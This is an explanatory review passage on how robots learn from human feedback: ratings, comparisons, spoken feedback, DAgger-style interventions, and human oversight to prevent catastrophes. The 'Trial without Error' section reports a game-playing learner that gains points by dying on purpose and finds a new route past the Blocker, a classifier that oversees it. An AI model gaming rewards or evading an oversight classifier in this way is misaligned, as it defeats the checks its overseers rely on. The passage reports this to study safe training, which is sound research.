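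Participants did not rate the mixed system as easier, though. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so participants waited about 11 minutes in total for the 15 comparisons, and several complained. One also found it hard to tell what was being asked. The program chose these comparisons by the older rule of eliminating as many candidate objectives as possible, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule gives its highest score to a pointless comparison of two identical motions. In later tests, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the physical arm, participants found comparisons chosen by information gain easier to answer.

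### Rating instead of comparing

A person has to watch two motions to compare them but only one to give a rating. Daniel and colleagues noted that a rating can also convey more than one bit. A four-point scale can convey up to two bits and a 12-point scale up to 3.6, if the person uses all the points about equally often. A rating can show that a motion is bad, whereas a comparison of two bad motions shows only which is less bad.

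Kharyal and colleagues designed a way to learn from ratings without deciding in advance how much reward each rating stands for. The program takes one clip from each rating class, predicts the total reward of each and ranks the clips by that prediction. It then adjusts the reward function to reduce

loss = (1/n) Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

where n is the number of classes. Suppose a person rates three clips 0, 1 and 2, and the program ranks them 1, 0 and 2. The first two are each off by one place, so the loss is 2/3. The program uses smoothed ranks in practice, since whole-number ranks would not tell it which way to adjust the reward.

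The researchers had eight people give 100 ratings per task on one or both of two simulated robots, an arm and a one-legged hopper. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a class, so their ratings carried less information than the 3.6 bits per rating that a 12-class scale allows. Robots trained with the researchers' method still learned faster and performed better than robots trained on the same ratings with an earlier method.

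Participants who rated clips reported an average workload of 2.05 on a version of NASA-TLX that runs from 1 to 7, which indicates that the work was light. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so it can't show whether rating was lighter than comparing, but Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found ratings less demanding. They also tested both kinds of feedback with scripted answers on six simulated tasks, allowing as many ratings as comparisons. Their method outperformed every rival by the end of training on four of the six tasks, even though a person would have had to watch only half as many clips to give the ratings as to make the comparisons.

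### Saying it in words

For some people, the physical effort of giving feedback matters more than how much information each answer provides. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with ten adults whose partial or complete paralysis limited the use of their arms. They wanted to find out how fast a kitchen robot should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should announce what it was doing. Participants watched videos of the robot fetching objects and gave feedback in three ways, in varying order.

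| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free language | Commented on each phase of the task, by speech or text | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Chose between configurations, up to 153 times | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 comparisons |

Comments ranged from four to 226 words. A language model sorted them into categories that occupational therapists use, such as muscle weakness or habits, and inferred what each person wanted and why. It then turned these preferences into yes-or-no rules for the robot, and a second model checked the rules for logical gaps. Participants generally agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the settings safe.

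Free language scored better than pairwise comparison on every part of NASA-TLX. People also found free language less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took two minutes longer. Its average scores for effort and frustration were slightly worse than the questionnaire's. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who was exhausted after coming straight from the comparisons. Without that person, one of only ten participants, free language scored better than the questionnaire on both.

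The comparison method was a weak baseline because it aimed to ask about all 153 pairs of the 18 options instead of selecting the most informative ones. Shankar and colleagues argue that even active selection would demand too much of this group, but they did not test it. Participants took about 44 seconds per comparison. *CRED* needed roughly ten well-chosen comparisons on its tabletop task with simulated users, which at that pace would take a little over seven minutes. That is only about a minute longer than free language took, but the tasks differ so much that this is at best a rough guide.

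The researchers also did not compare the robot behaviour that the three methods produced, so the study shows that talking was less tiring but not whether it taught the robot as much. The questionnaire was the fastest method because the researchers already knew which three settings mattered. They point out that someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new ability or situation, and the four minutes it took do not include that work.

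### Telling the person what is missing

A robot can also get more from a demonstration by telling the person what to focus on. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), like *Asking Smarter Questions*, addresses demonstrations in which the teacher neglected something. Its program tries to identify the neglected feature. A feature's value should vary little between demonstrations if the teacher cares about it, and widely if they neglect it. The program compares the observed variation with that of simulated teachers who either attend to the feature or ignore it. It then names the feature that was probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations.

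The researchers tested the request, but not the detection, on 12 people who guided a physical arm by hand. In one condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first performed the motion it currently rated best. In a third, it named the feature it was unsure about, and the feature it named was always the right one. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. The table shows the change in how well the learned objective picked out good motions, as a share of the range from the worst motion to the best.

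| Before the demonstrations | Change in learned objective | NASA-TLX workload | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its current motion | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Extra demonstrations improved the objective only when a feature was named, and otherwise made it slightly worse. Workload, preference and demonstration time did not differ significantly. People moved the same arm through the same motion either way, so naming the feature made the same physical work more useful. Some liked having one thing to concentrate on, while others found it easier to correct a motion they had just seen.

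Much of the gain came from how the program used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program used the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature and relied on the old ones for the rest. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations changed the objective by −0.017, about as bad as having no guidance. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But the weighting is justified only if the feature the person was attending to is known, and in the other conditions it was not. People who watched the robot's motion often misjudged which feature was the problem.

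### Letting the robot choose how to ask

If a robot can ask for several kinds of feedback, it can weigh what each would teach against what it would cost. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, let a program choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no judgments of a single motion. For each type i, the program finds the query with the highest expected information gain, G_i. It then picks the type with the highest value of

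G_i / log c_i

where c_i is the cost of that type. They assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no judgment. These costs were examples, not measurements of how long people take.

The logarithm makes a large difference. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no judgment, but the logarithm of its cost is only 1.9 times as large. With invented figures for the information gain, the rule can choose the most expensive query where a plain ratio would choose the cheapest:

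| Type of query | Invented gain (bits) | Cost | Gain / log cost | Gain / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3.0 | 20 | **1.00** | 0.15 |
| Correction | 2.0 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Comparison | 0.9 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Yes or no | 0.8 | 5 | 0.50 | **0.16** |

The rule also depends on the unit of effort. If effort were measured in minutes and someone converted it to seconds, the demonstration would count as only 1.2 times as much effort as the yes-or-no judgment, although the actual effort had not changed. Dividing by the effort itself avoids this. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes that simpler ratio, bits per unit of effort, and estimates the effort each kind of question takes, though for sorting words rather than teaching robots.

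Fitzgerald and colleagues tested their program on four simulated problems. When all types of feedback were set to take equal effort, it began with a demonstration where one was available, then asked mostly for comparisons. With the assigned effort values, it asked more yes-or-no questions. On average, it learned better than programs that used only one type and one that always took three demonstrations before turning to comparisons. Choosing the type mattered most when every query began from the same starting state, because a second demonstration from there would largely repeat the first.

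The teacher in these tests was a script that always gave the best answer it could find, so its demonstrations counted as high-effort but were never clumsy. Bıyık and colleagues' participants, who used keyboards, could give clumsy demonstrations. A program that expects perfect demonstrations will ask for too many of them. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest assuming a different error rate for each type of feedback.

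Bıyık and colleagues add a rule for when to stop asking questions. Their program takes each question's expected information gain, subtracts a penalty for the effort it takes to answer, and stops when the result is negative for every question. Someone must first decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth, which depends on how much harm a wrong objective would do later. They also prove that, under their model of how people behave, collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much expected information as collecting them afterwards. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but a program that has already seen one can ask better questions.

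The person can also choose which kind of feedback to give, since they know which is easiest at that moment. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains one set of reward models on all three kinds of feedback, in whatever order the teacher provides them. In simulations and a user study, robots using this method learned manipulation tasks more accurately than those using earlier methods, especially when the objective was new or unexpected.

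### When one rich answer beats many cheap ones

Feedback that is slow to give is worth asking for if it takes less time than the combined quick answers it replaces. The studies allow a rough estimate of this, although they timed different people on different tasks.

| Feedback | Measured time | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | About 10 s by remote control (Luo and colleagues); 15–17 s by hand (Merker and colleagues) | A whole motion |
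| Push | Part of a 15 s motion (Bajcsy and colleagues) | A better version of the current path |
| Comparison | 3–5 s (Christiano and colleagues); about 44 s (Shankar and colleagues) | At most one bit |
| Free language | About 6 min for a whole task (Shankar and colleagues) | Several preferences, with reasons |

In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, the first demonstration saved 10 to 25 comparisons. Those comparisons would take a person 40 to 100 seconds at four seconds each, or 7 to 18 minutes at 44 seconds each. A person who can steer the robot well can give a demonstration in less than 20 seconds, so the first one saves time even if comparisons are quick.

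Later demonstrations teach the robot much less than the first. In the keyboard study, which used a simulated teacher for this test, five demonstrations taught the robot about as much as one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Each of the four additional demonstrations therefore taught it as much as just under four comparisons, which take about 15 seconds at the quick rate. A demonstration takes roughly as long, not counting the time to reset the objects. From the second demonstration on, quick comparisons are therefore about as good a use of time, and better if resets are slow. If each comparison means 45 seconds of waiting or watching a physical arm perform twice, demonstrations remain the better choice for longer.

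This arithmetic assumes good demonstrations. A clumsy demonstration can mislead the robot about many features at once, whereas a wrong comparison conveys at most one bit, and a later answer can cancel it. Comparisons are therefore safer when the controls are awkward or the person cannot perform the task, as with many of Shankar and colleagues' participants. They are also better when the robot already moves competently and only one trade-off remains to be settled. If a designer can list the few settings that matter, a short questionnaire may take less time than any of these methods.

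## Who should decide when the human steps in?

Demonstrations mostly show a robot the situations a competent person gets into. A good racing-kart driver stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings hardly show what to do at the edge. A policy that copies them will eventually make a small error and drift closer to the edge than the driver ever went. The recordings give it less guidance there, so it makes more errors.

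Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated this drift with a racing game whose track floats in space. A human expert drove, and a simple controller learned to steer from the picture on the screen. More laps of expert driving did not make the controller fall off less often, because each lap looked much like the one before. They also trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program. The policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get away from it.

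A person can supply the missing examples by helping while the robot runs. Either the person or the robot can decide when that help comes. The choice affects how long the person has to watch and how many failures go unnoticed.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

Suppose a policy trained to copy an expert picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's mistakes can add as much as T²ε to the total penalty.

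The number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the trial's length when one mistake throws off every step after it. If a policy errs once in 1,000 steps and then stays off course until the trial ends, a trial of 100 steps contains about five bad steps on average, and a trial of 200 steps contains about 19. If the policy gets back on course within five steps, the averages are 0.5 and 1, and they grow in proportion to the length of the trial.

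Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to achieve this slower growth. The program first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then lets that policy drive while the expert indicates, for every situation the policy gets into, what they would have done. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set and starts another round. In the kart game, with one lap per round, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15. The guarantee is

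J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

where J(π) is the total cost of the robot's policy and J(π*) is the expert's. ε is now the error rate that the best available policy achieves on the combined data. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

The guarantee requires mistakes to be recoverable. If one wrong move drops the cup, u can grow with the length of the task, and the bound is then no better than the one for copying. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to the task's length. The proof needs a training loss that is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it has one clear minimum. The kart's linear controller had such a loss, but deep neural networks generally do not. The expert also has to label every situation the robot visits, and the robot has to get into trouble before the expert can label those situations.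 The game automatically put a fallen kart back on the track, but a physical robot would need a reset.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying can also achieve linear growth if the program trains with a logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the policy uses one rule throughout the task and that this rule can represent the expert's behaviour. Under these assumptions, interactive labels bring no general improvement unless the set of possible policies has some further structure.

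Motor commands, unlike chess moves, vary continuously, so a robot's copy of an expert's action can be slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, with continuous actions, copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system that damps disturbances by itself, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. In such systems, policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the problem, as can sufficiently varied demonstrations. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only by observing the expert can rule out exponential growth.

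These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues tested copying on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found that the shortfall from copying, as a share of the available reward, did not grow with the length of the walk. The theory therefore supports interaction most strongly in unstable tasks such as balancing, and less strongly where small errors have no consequence.

### When the person decides

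In the simplest form of DAgger, the robot drives the car while a human expert turns a steering wheel that has no effect. In another form, the program makes a weighted random choice at every time step between the person's action and the robot's, which the person may experience as a lag in the controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that both arrangements change how people steer, so the robot learns from worse examples.

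In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the robot drives until the person judges that it is in trouble. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The program records the person's actions only during these recoveries and retrains the policy after each round. Later studies of robot reinforcement learning use HG-DAgger as a baseline.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Each method began with a policy trained to copy 10,000 of the driver's actions, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the coin toss gave the person control less often. The team also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. In testing, the policy trained only by copying left the road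 six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, while HG-DAgger's stayed on the road and had no collisions. The team cautions that the test drives were too limited to establish a difference.

The takeovers also helped to identify dangerous situations. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the program measured the policy's "doubt" by how much their outputs varied. The program set a threshold at the average doubt during the last quarter of the takeovers. When the team started the finished policy in simulated situations above this threshold, the policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre and left the road about 20 times as often as in situations below it.

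HG-DAgger needs a person to watch throughout, and Kelly and colleagues note that it does not suit jobs in which that person cannot quickly recognise danger and respond. Human gating therefore reduces failed trials by increasing the time a person spends watching.

People are also poor at watching for rare events. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A robot may hold attention better than a clock hand, but the task becomes more like Mackworth's as the robot improves and the person has less to do. The memory-card arm's practice session lasted an hour and a half. Kelly and colleagues did not report whether their driver's reactions slowed over a session, so the size of this effect in robot training is uncertain.

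### When the robot decides

In a robot-gated method, the program determines when the person steps in, and the person can do something else until then. Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced an early version, SafeDAgger, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a second network to predict, without consulting the expert, whether the driving policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a fixed threshold. If so, the expert drove and the policy learned from the expert's actions. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger and completed more laps without a crash. The expert was a rule-based driving program, so the test could not measure how a person would cope with the handovers.

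With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth every few moments when the predicted difference hovers around it. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the time this switching takes with a person who supplies 20 actions. Each takeover involves two switches of control. If each switch takes as long as L actions, ten two-action takeovers take 20L + 20 units of time in total, while two ten-action takeovers take 4L + 20. With L at 5, the totals are 120 and 40.

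LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to keep control from switching constantly between the program and the person. The program calls the person when the predicted difference between the policy's actions and the person's exceeds the higher threshold. While the person is in control, the program measures the actual difference by comparing each of their actions with what the policy would have done, and it takes control back only when this difference falls below the lower threshold. During training, it also adds small random disturbances to the person's actions, so that they demonstrate recoveries from a wider range of positions.

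On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger switched control between the robot and its supervisor 46–79% less often than SafeDAgger and performed at least as well. The supervisor in these simulations was another program. In a separate test, a person helped a physical robot smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. The robot used each method's rule for when to ask for help but did not learn from the help.

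| Ten cloth-folding trials | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 | 8 |
| Switches of control | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | 34 | 43 |

The person took more actions under LazyDAgger's rule than under SafeDAgger's but switched less often. If a switch takes as long as L actions, the total human time, measured in actions, is 21L + 43 under LazyDAgger's rule and 53L + 34 under SafeDAgger's. LazyDAgger's rule therefore takes less human time whenever a switch lasts longer than about 0.3 of an action. It failed twice, both times because the robot needed help and did not request it. SafeDAgger's rule had three failures of this kind.

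### Novelty, risk and a budget

Predicted disagreement between the robot and the person is an unreliable sign of danger. A gripper moving through open air can safely take a different path from the one the person would choose, but even a tiny difference matters when it closes on an object. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces this signal with two tests, and the robot asks for help if either one is triggered.

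The first test checks whether a situation is unfamiliar. The program trains five versions of the policy on different random samples of the person's actions. Their outputs tend to agree in situations the data cover well and differ elsewhere, so the program uses the variance of the outputs to measure novelty.

A robot can also fail in familiar places, such as the moment when a ring has to go over a peg. The second test therefore estimates Q, the chance that the robot will complete the task by itself from its current situation, and defines risk as 1 − Q. The program learns Q by working backwards from success:

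target for Q = 1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0.9999 × Q at the next step

Each update passes some of the value of a success back to the step before it, so situations from which the robot usually succeeds end up with high values. The estimate only has to be precise enough to separate risky moments from ordinary ones.

Someone still has to decide how much novelty or risk is too much. With ThriftyDAgger, the user chooses how often the robot should request help, such as at 1% of time steps. The program then sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the situations the robot has visited exceed each one. After 5,000 situations, the 50 most novel and the 50 riskiest would be above the thresholds. The program recalculates the thresholds after every trial. Once the person takes over, they keep control until the difference between their actions and the policy's is below average and the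 risk is below its median.

The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the person stays in control. In a simulated task with a 1% budget, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%. The budget also reflects the person's availability rather than the robot's need, so a robot that needs help in 10% of situations will still ask in only about 1% to 2% of them.

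In that task, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. ThriftyDAgger's finished policy succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided tests and HG-DAgger's in 57. Hoque and colleagues conclude that their program chose moments for human intervention that were at least as informative as those a person chose. But the person's takeovers lasted longer under ThriftyDAgger. Beyond the initial demonstrations, the person supplied about 4,150 actions under ThriftyDAgger and 1,700 under HG-DAgger, and the extra data may account for much of the gap in success. In simulated block stacking, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions but succeeded in 52 tests, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger.

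The team then had a surgical robot thread a cable in a figure eight around four pegs, guided only by camera images. A policy that copied 25 demonstrations failed all 15 of its tests. Both interactive methods did much better after 1,500 more time steps of training.

| Cable routing | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in training | 31 | 27 |
| Human actions during takeovers | 301 | 347 |
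| Failed training trials | 0 of 20 | 2 of 21 |
| Unaided successes after training | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The difference between 10 and 12 successes is too small to favour either method. Letting the robot request help worked about as well as letting the person decide when to step in, and nobody had to watch continuously, but two trials failed that a watching person might have saved. ThriftyDAgger also ran the policy alone for five trials after every 500 steps to train its estimate of risk, which added roughly 15 trials to a session that otherwise had 21. These extra trials are not in the table, although on a physical robot each one needs a reset and may fail.

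### What people do with the time

The time that robot gating saves is useful only if people can do something else with it. In the *ThriftyDAgger* user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots placing rings over pegs. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing.

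| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Time spent steering | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |
| Length of session | 793 s | 613 s | 610 s | 626 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs. Because HG-DAgger occupied people for the whole session, it took about 155 seconds of human attention per completed task, compared with 40 seconds for ThriftyDAgger. Part of that gap is an artefact of the extra time the computer needed to draw all three robots at once. Participants reported more mental demand and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. The team suggests that three robots were hard to follow at once and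 that SafeDAgger interrupted people too often.

Watching one robot is easier than watching three, so the advantage is probably smaller than in the study for someone supervising a single robot arm. How to divide a person's attention among many robots is a separate problem. The robots in the study could also wait safely for help, and even with ThriftyDAgger they stood idle for an average of 26 of the 350 time steps. A robot arm above a table can usually stop and wait too, but a car moving at speed cannot.

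Robot gating saves human time only if the robot rarely misses a moment when it needs help, or if the resulting failures do little harm. In an invented example, an hour of training takes 60 minutes of human time if the person decides when to step in. If the robot decides, it asks for help 12 times and each takeover lasts a minute, including the switches, which saves 48 minutes. If each additional failure requires a two-minute reset, robot gating still takes less human time with fewer than 24 of them. But if a failure breaks a part that takes an hour to replace, that one failure takes more time than robot gating saved.

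### Does the timing of requests matter?

Hoque and colleagues did not compare ThriftyDAgger with a program that calls for help at random, so their tests cannot show how much of the benefit came from the timing of the help rather than from the help itself.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) did include random asking. Its method, SPARQ, tracks a measure of progress, such as the distance to the goal, and asks for help when progress worsens by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps. After each request it must wait before asking again, and it stops asking when its budget runs out. The paper tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that learned to pick up a cube by reinforcement learning over 50,000 time steps.

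| When the robot asked | Final success rate | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ needed half as many requests as constant asking, but random asking needed slightly fewer than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was simple enough for help to be useful at almost any moment. The robot only had to choose a position on a table, and it already received a reward for getting closer to the cube. They expect selective asking to matter more in harder tasks, but this experiment gives no evidence of that. SPARQ did spread its requests more evenly over time, which may be easier for the person answering them.

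The feedback almost certainly came from a program. The paper refers to a "human oracle" but describes no participants and no way for a person to give answers, and one condition required an answer at every time step. The results show how many requests the learning algorithm needed, but not how people would respond to them.

### Prompted and volunteered feedback

People's feedback can also depend on whether the robot asked for it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this in virtual reality at the German Aerospace Center. Participants sorted objects in a workshop while a humanoid robot delivered crates and took them away, crossing the paths of two other robots. They answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For 21 people, the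 question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Another 23 could open it whenever they liked. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, and afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires about workload and how safe they had felt.

People who were prompted gave 9.2 answers on average, and those who volunteered answers gave 5.2. The analysis found no credible difference in workload or in time per answer, so the additional answers appeared to add little burden. But 93% of prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of volunteered ones, and the prompted answers bore almost no relation to how safe people had felt. Each unit on the normalised safety scale nearly tripled the odds of a thumbs-up among volunteers but raised them by about 7% among prompted people, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This difference between the groups was credible but imprecise, estimated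 at 1.0 on the log-odds scale with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 1.9.

Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people asked for feedback on a schedule judge the last few moments, though their sense of safety also depends on earlier close passes. They also suggest that volunteered feedback is more sensitive to physical danger, measured by how soon the robot would have hit the person if it had kept going. The evidence for this second claim is weak because the interval includes zero and, if their model codes a thumbs-up as 1, the estimate suggests the opposite.

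The design may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. The prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The word "sufficient" may also have encouraged it, because an automatic stop prevented every collision and so the distance was always sufficient in one sense. The prompted group gave so few negative answers that there was little variation to correlate with anything else. Another limitation is that the participants worked at the institute. The researchers showed that volunteered feedback described people's feelings better, but they did not train a robot on either set of answers, so they did not show that a robot would learn more from it.

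They also excluded four of the original 48 participants for giving no feedback. A robot that waits for people to volunteer feedback may learn nothing from some of them, and it cannot tell whether a silent person is content or busy.

Prompting on a fixed schedule is the crudest kind of robot gating. A robot could do better by asking just after passing close to someone, but only if it can detect that it did. ThriftyDAgger can learn to estimate risk because a program can check whether the ring is on the peg, but no program can check in the same way whether someone felt safe. The robot is therefore better placed to decide when it needs help with a task, but when to object to its behavior is better left to the person.

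A system can let both the person and the robot decide. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the person could correct the robot at any time and the robot could ask for a demonstration when its confidence was low. They objected that requests from the robot bring back the switching of control that disturbs a human driver. That objection is strongest when the person has to take the controls of a moving robot, and much weaker when the robot can stop and wait or needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

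## What do failed early trials cost, and can they be prevented?

Whether the person or the robot decides when to transfer control, some trials fail before help arrives. In the sum C = W + n·h + f·(r + d), every failure has the same reset time r and damage d. Real failures range from a missed grasp to a serious injury, and a method that prevents most of them may still fail to prevent the most serious ones.

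### What a failure costs

| Kind of failure | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted attempt | The gripper closes on air and the arm tries again | Robot time |
| Manual reset | The arm pushes an object out of its own reach | A minute or two of human time |
| Broken part | The arm knocks over a vase | A replacement, and the time to fetch and fit it |
| Irreversible harm | A car hits a pedestrian | No agreed price |

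In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) use the term "intervention-requiring failure" for anything the robot cannot fix by itself, such as spilling water, breaking a glass or knocking something off the table. A missed grasp does not count, since the arm can try again.

In a hypothetical example, a robot fails 60 times while it learns. Fifty failures are wasted attempts that take no human time, and nine need a two-minute reset. The last one breaks a sensor that takes two hours to replace. The failures take 138 minutes of human time in total, including 120 minutes to replace the sensor. Preventing only the 50 wasted attempts would cut the number of failures by 83% but save no human time.

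Irreversible harm cannot be included in the sum. As Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn*, a self-driving car cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely later. An owner can count a broken sensor as minutes of work, but for injuries most owners would set a limit on the risk and provide whatever supervision keeps the robot within it.

### Why a penalty comes too late

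A robot that learns by trial and error fails most at the start, when it has learned the least. Its first actions are close to random unless it begins with demonstrations or a pretrained model.

A penalty can teach a program not to repeat a harmful action, but it cannot prevent the first one if the program learns about the penalty only by taking that action. Suppose a program estimates the scores for pushing a glass gently and for pushing it hard, and both estimates start at zero. A gentle push actually scores 5 points, while a hard push breaks the glass and scores −1,000. Because the estimates are equal, the program chooses at random, and half the time its first push is a hard one. Raising the penalty to a million points does not change this, because the penalty affects the estimate only after the glass has broken. If each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the observed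 score, the first breakage lowers it from 0 to −100, and the program then chooses the gentle push. *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) raises the same problem for a car that learns from practice trips and receives a penalty for running someone over.

A learner without prior knowledge has to make at least one mistake of each kind. It doesn't have to make every possible mistake, since breaking a glass may also teach it to be careful with a cup. Some standard algorithms begin by trying every available action once, which is sensible only if no action can do lasting damage.

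### A person who blocks every disaster

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train a learner without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer would never accept, even at the start of training. Their learners played Atari video games and could do no physical damage, so the researchers chose which events counted as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, a version of table tennis, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

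For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers acted as overseer and watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the program chose a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. The researchers stored every frame, the program's chosen action and whether the overseer had blocked it. They then trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", to predict the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold low because blocking a safe action was better than letting a catastrophic one through. The Blocker replaced the overseer for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, while the game ran at normal speed.

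Learners without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners overseen by the person and then the Blocker had none in Pong or Space Invaders, and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

The Blocker trained on one Pong player also worked for players with different learning algorithms. It even stopped every catastrophe by a program the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. One person's 4.5 hours of work could therefore protect several learners, at least in a game where the danger was easy to recognise.

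Road Runner was harder because the program could gain points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another way, by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer. The Blocker's training data presumably contained few examples like it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A learner that explores for millions of steps will tend to find situations its overseer handles badly, so a classifier that works well at first may fail later.

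### Why the robot may repeat the mistake

The researchers also trained programs that received the same penalties but had no Blocker to stop them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the most a program could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. These programs caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but the rate never appeared to reach zero.

One possible reason was that the Pong program picked its actions partly at random, and another was forgetting. To tell the two apart, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained program that still had a Blocker attempted a catastrophic action.

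| Catastrophic attempts per game of Pong | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Program picks actions partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Program always takes its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not reduce the attempts while the program was still learning. They fell only when learning stopped, so forgetting was the likely cause. Once a program avoids the forbidden zone, it gets no new experience of it, and updates from other situations gradually overwrite what it learned there. Even after the program had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 30%. Without a Blocker, it would have had to fail again occasionally to relearn the danger.

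A long run without accidents is weak evidence that a robot no longer needs supervision. The safeguard has to stay in place as long as the robot's policy keeps changing.

### How long would someone have to watch?

*Trial without Error* includes a formula for the time a person spends watching, which is W in the cost sum:

W = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person needs per frame, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of frames the person sees for each of those examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

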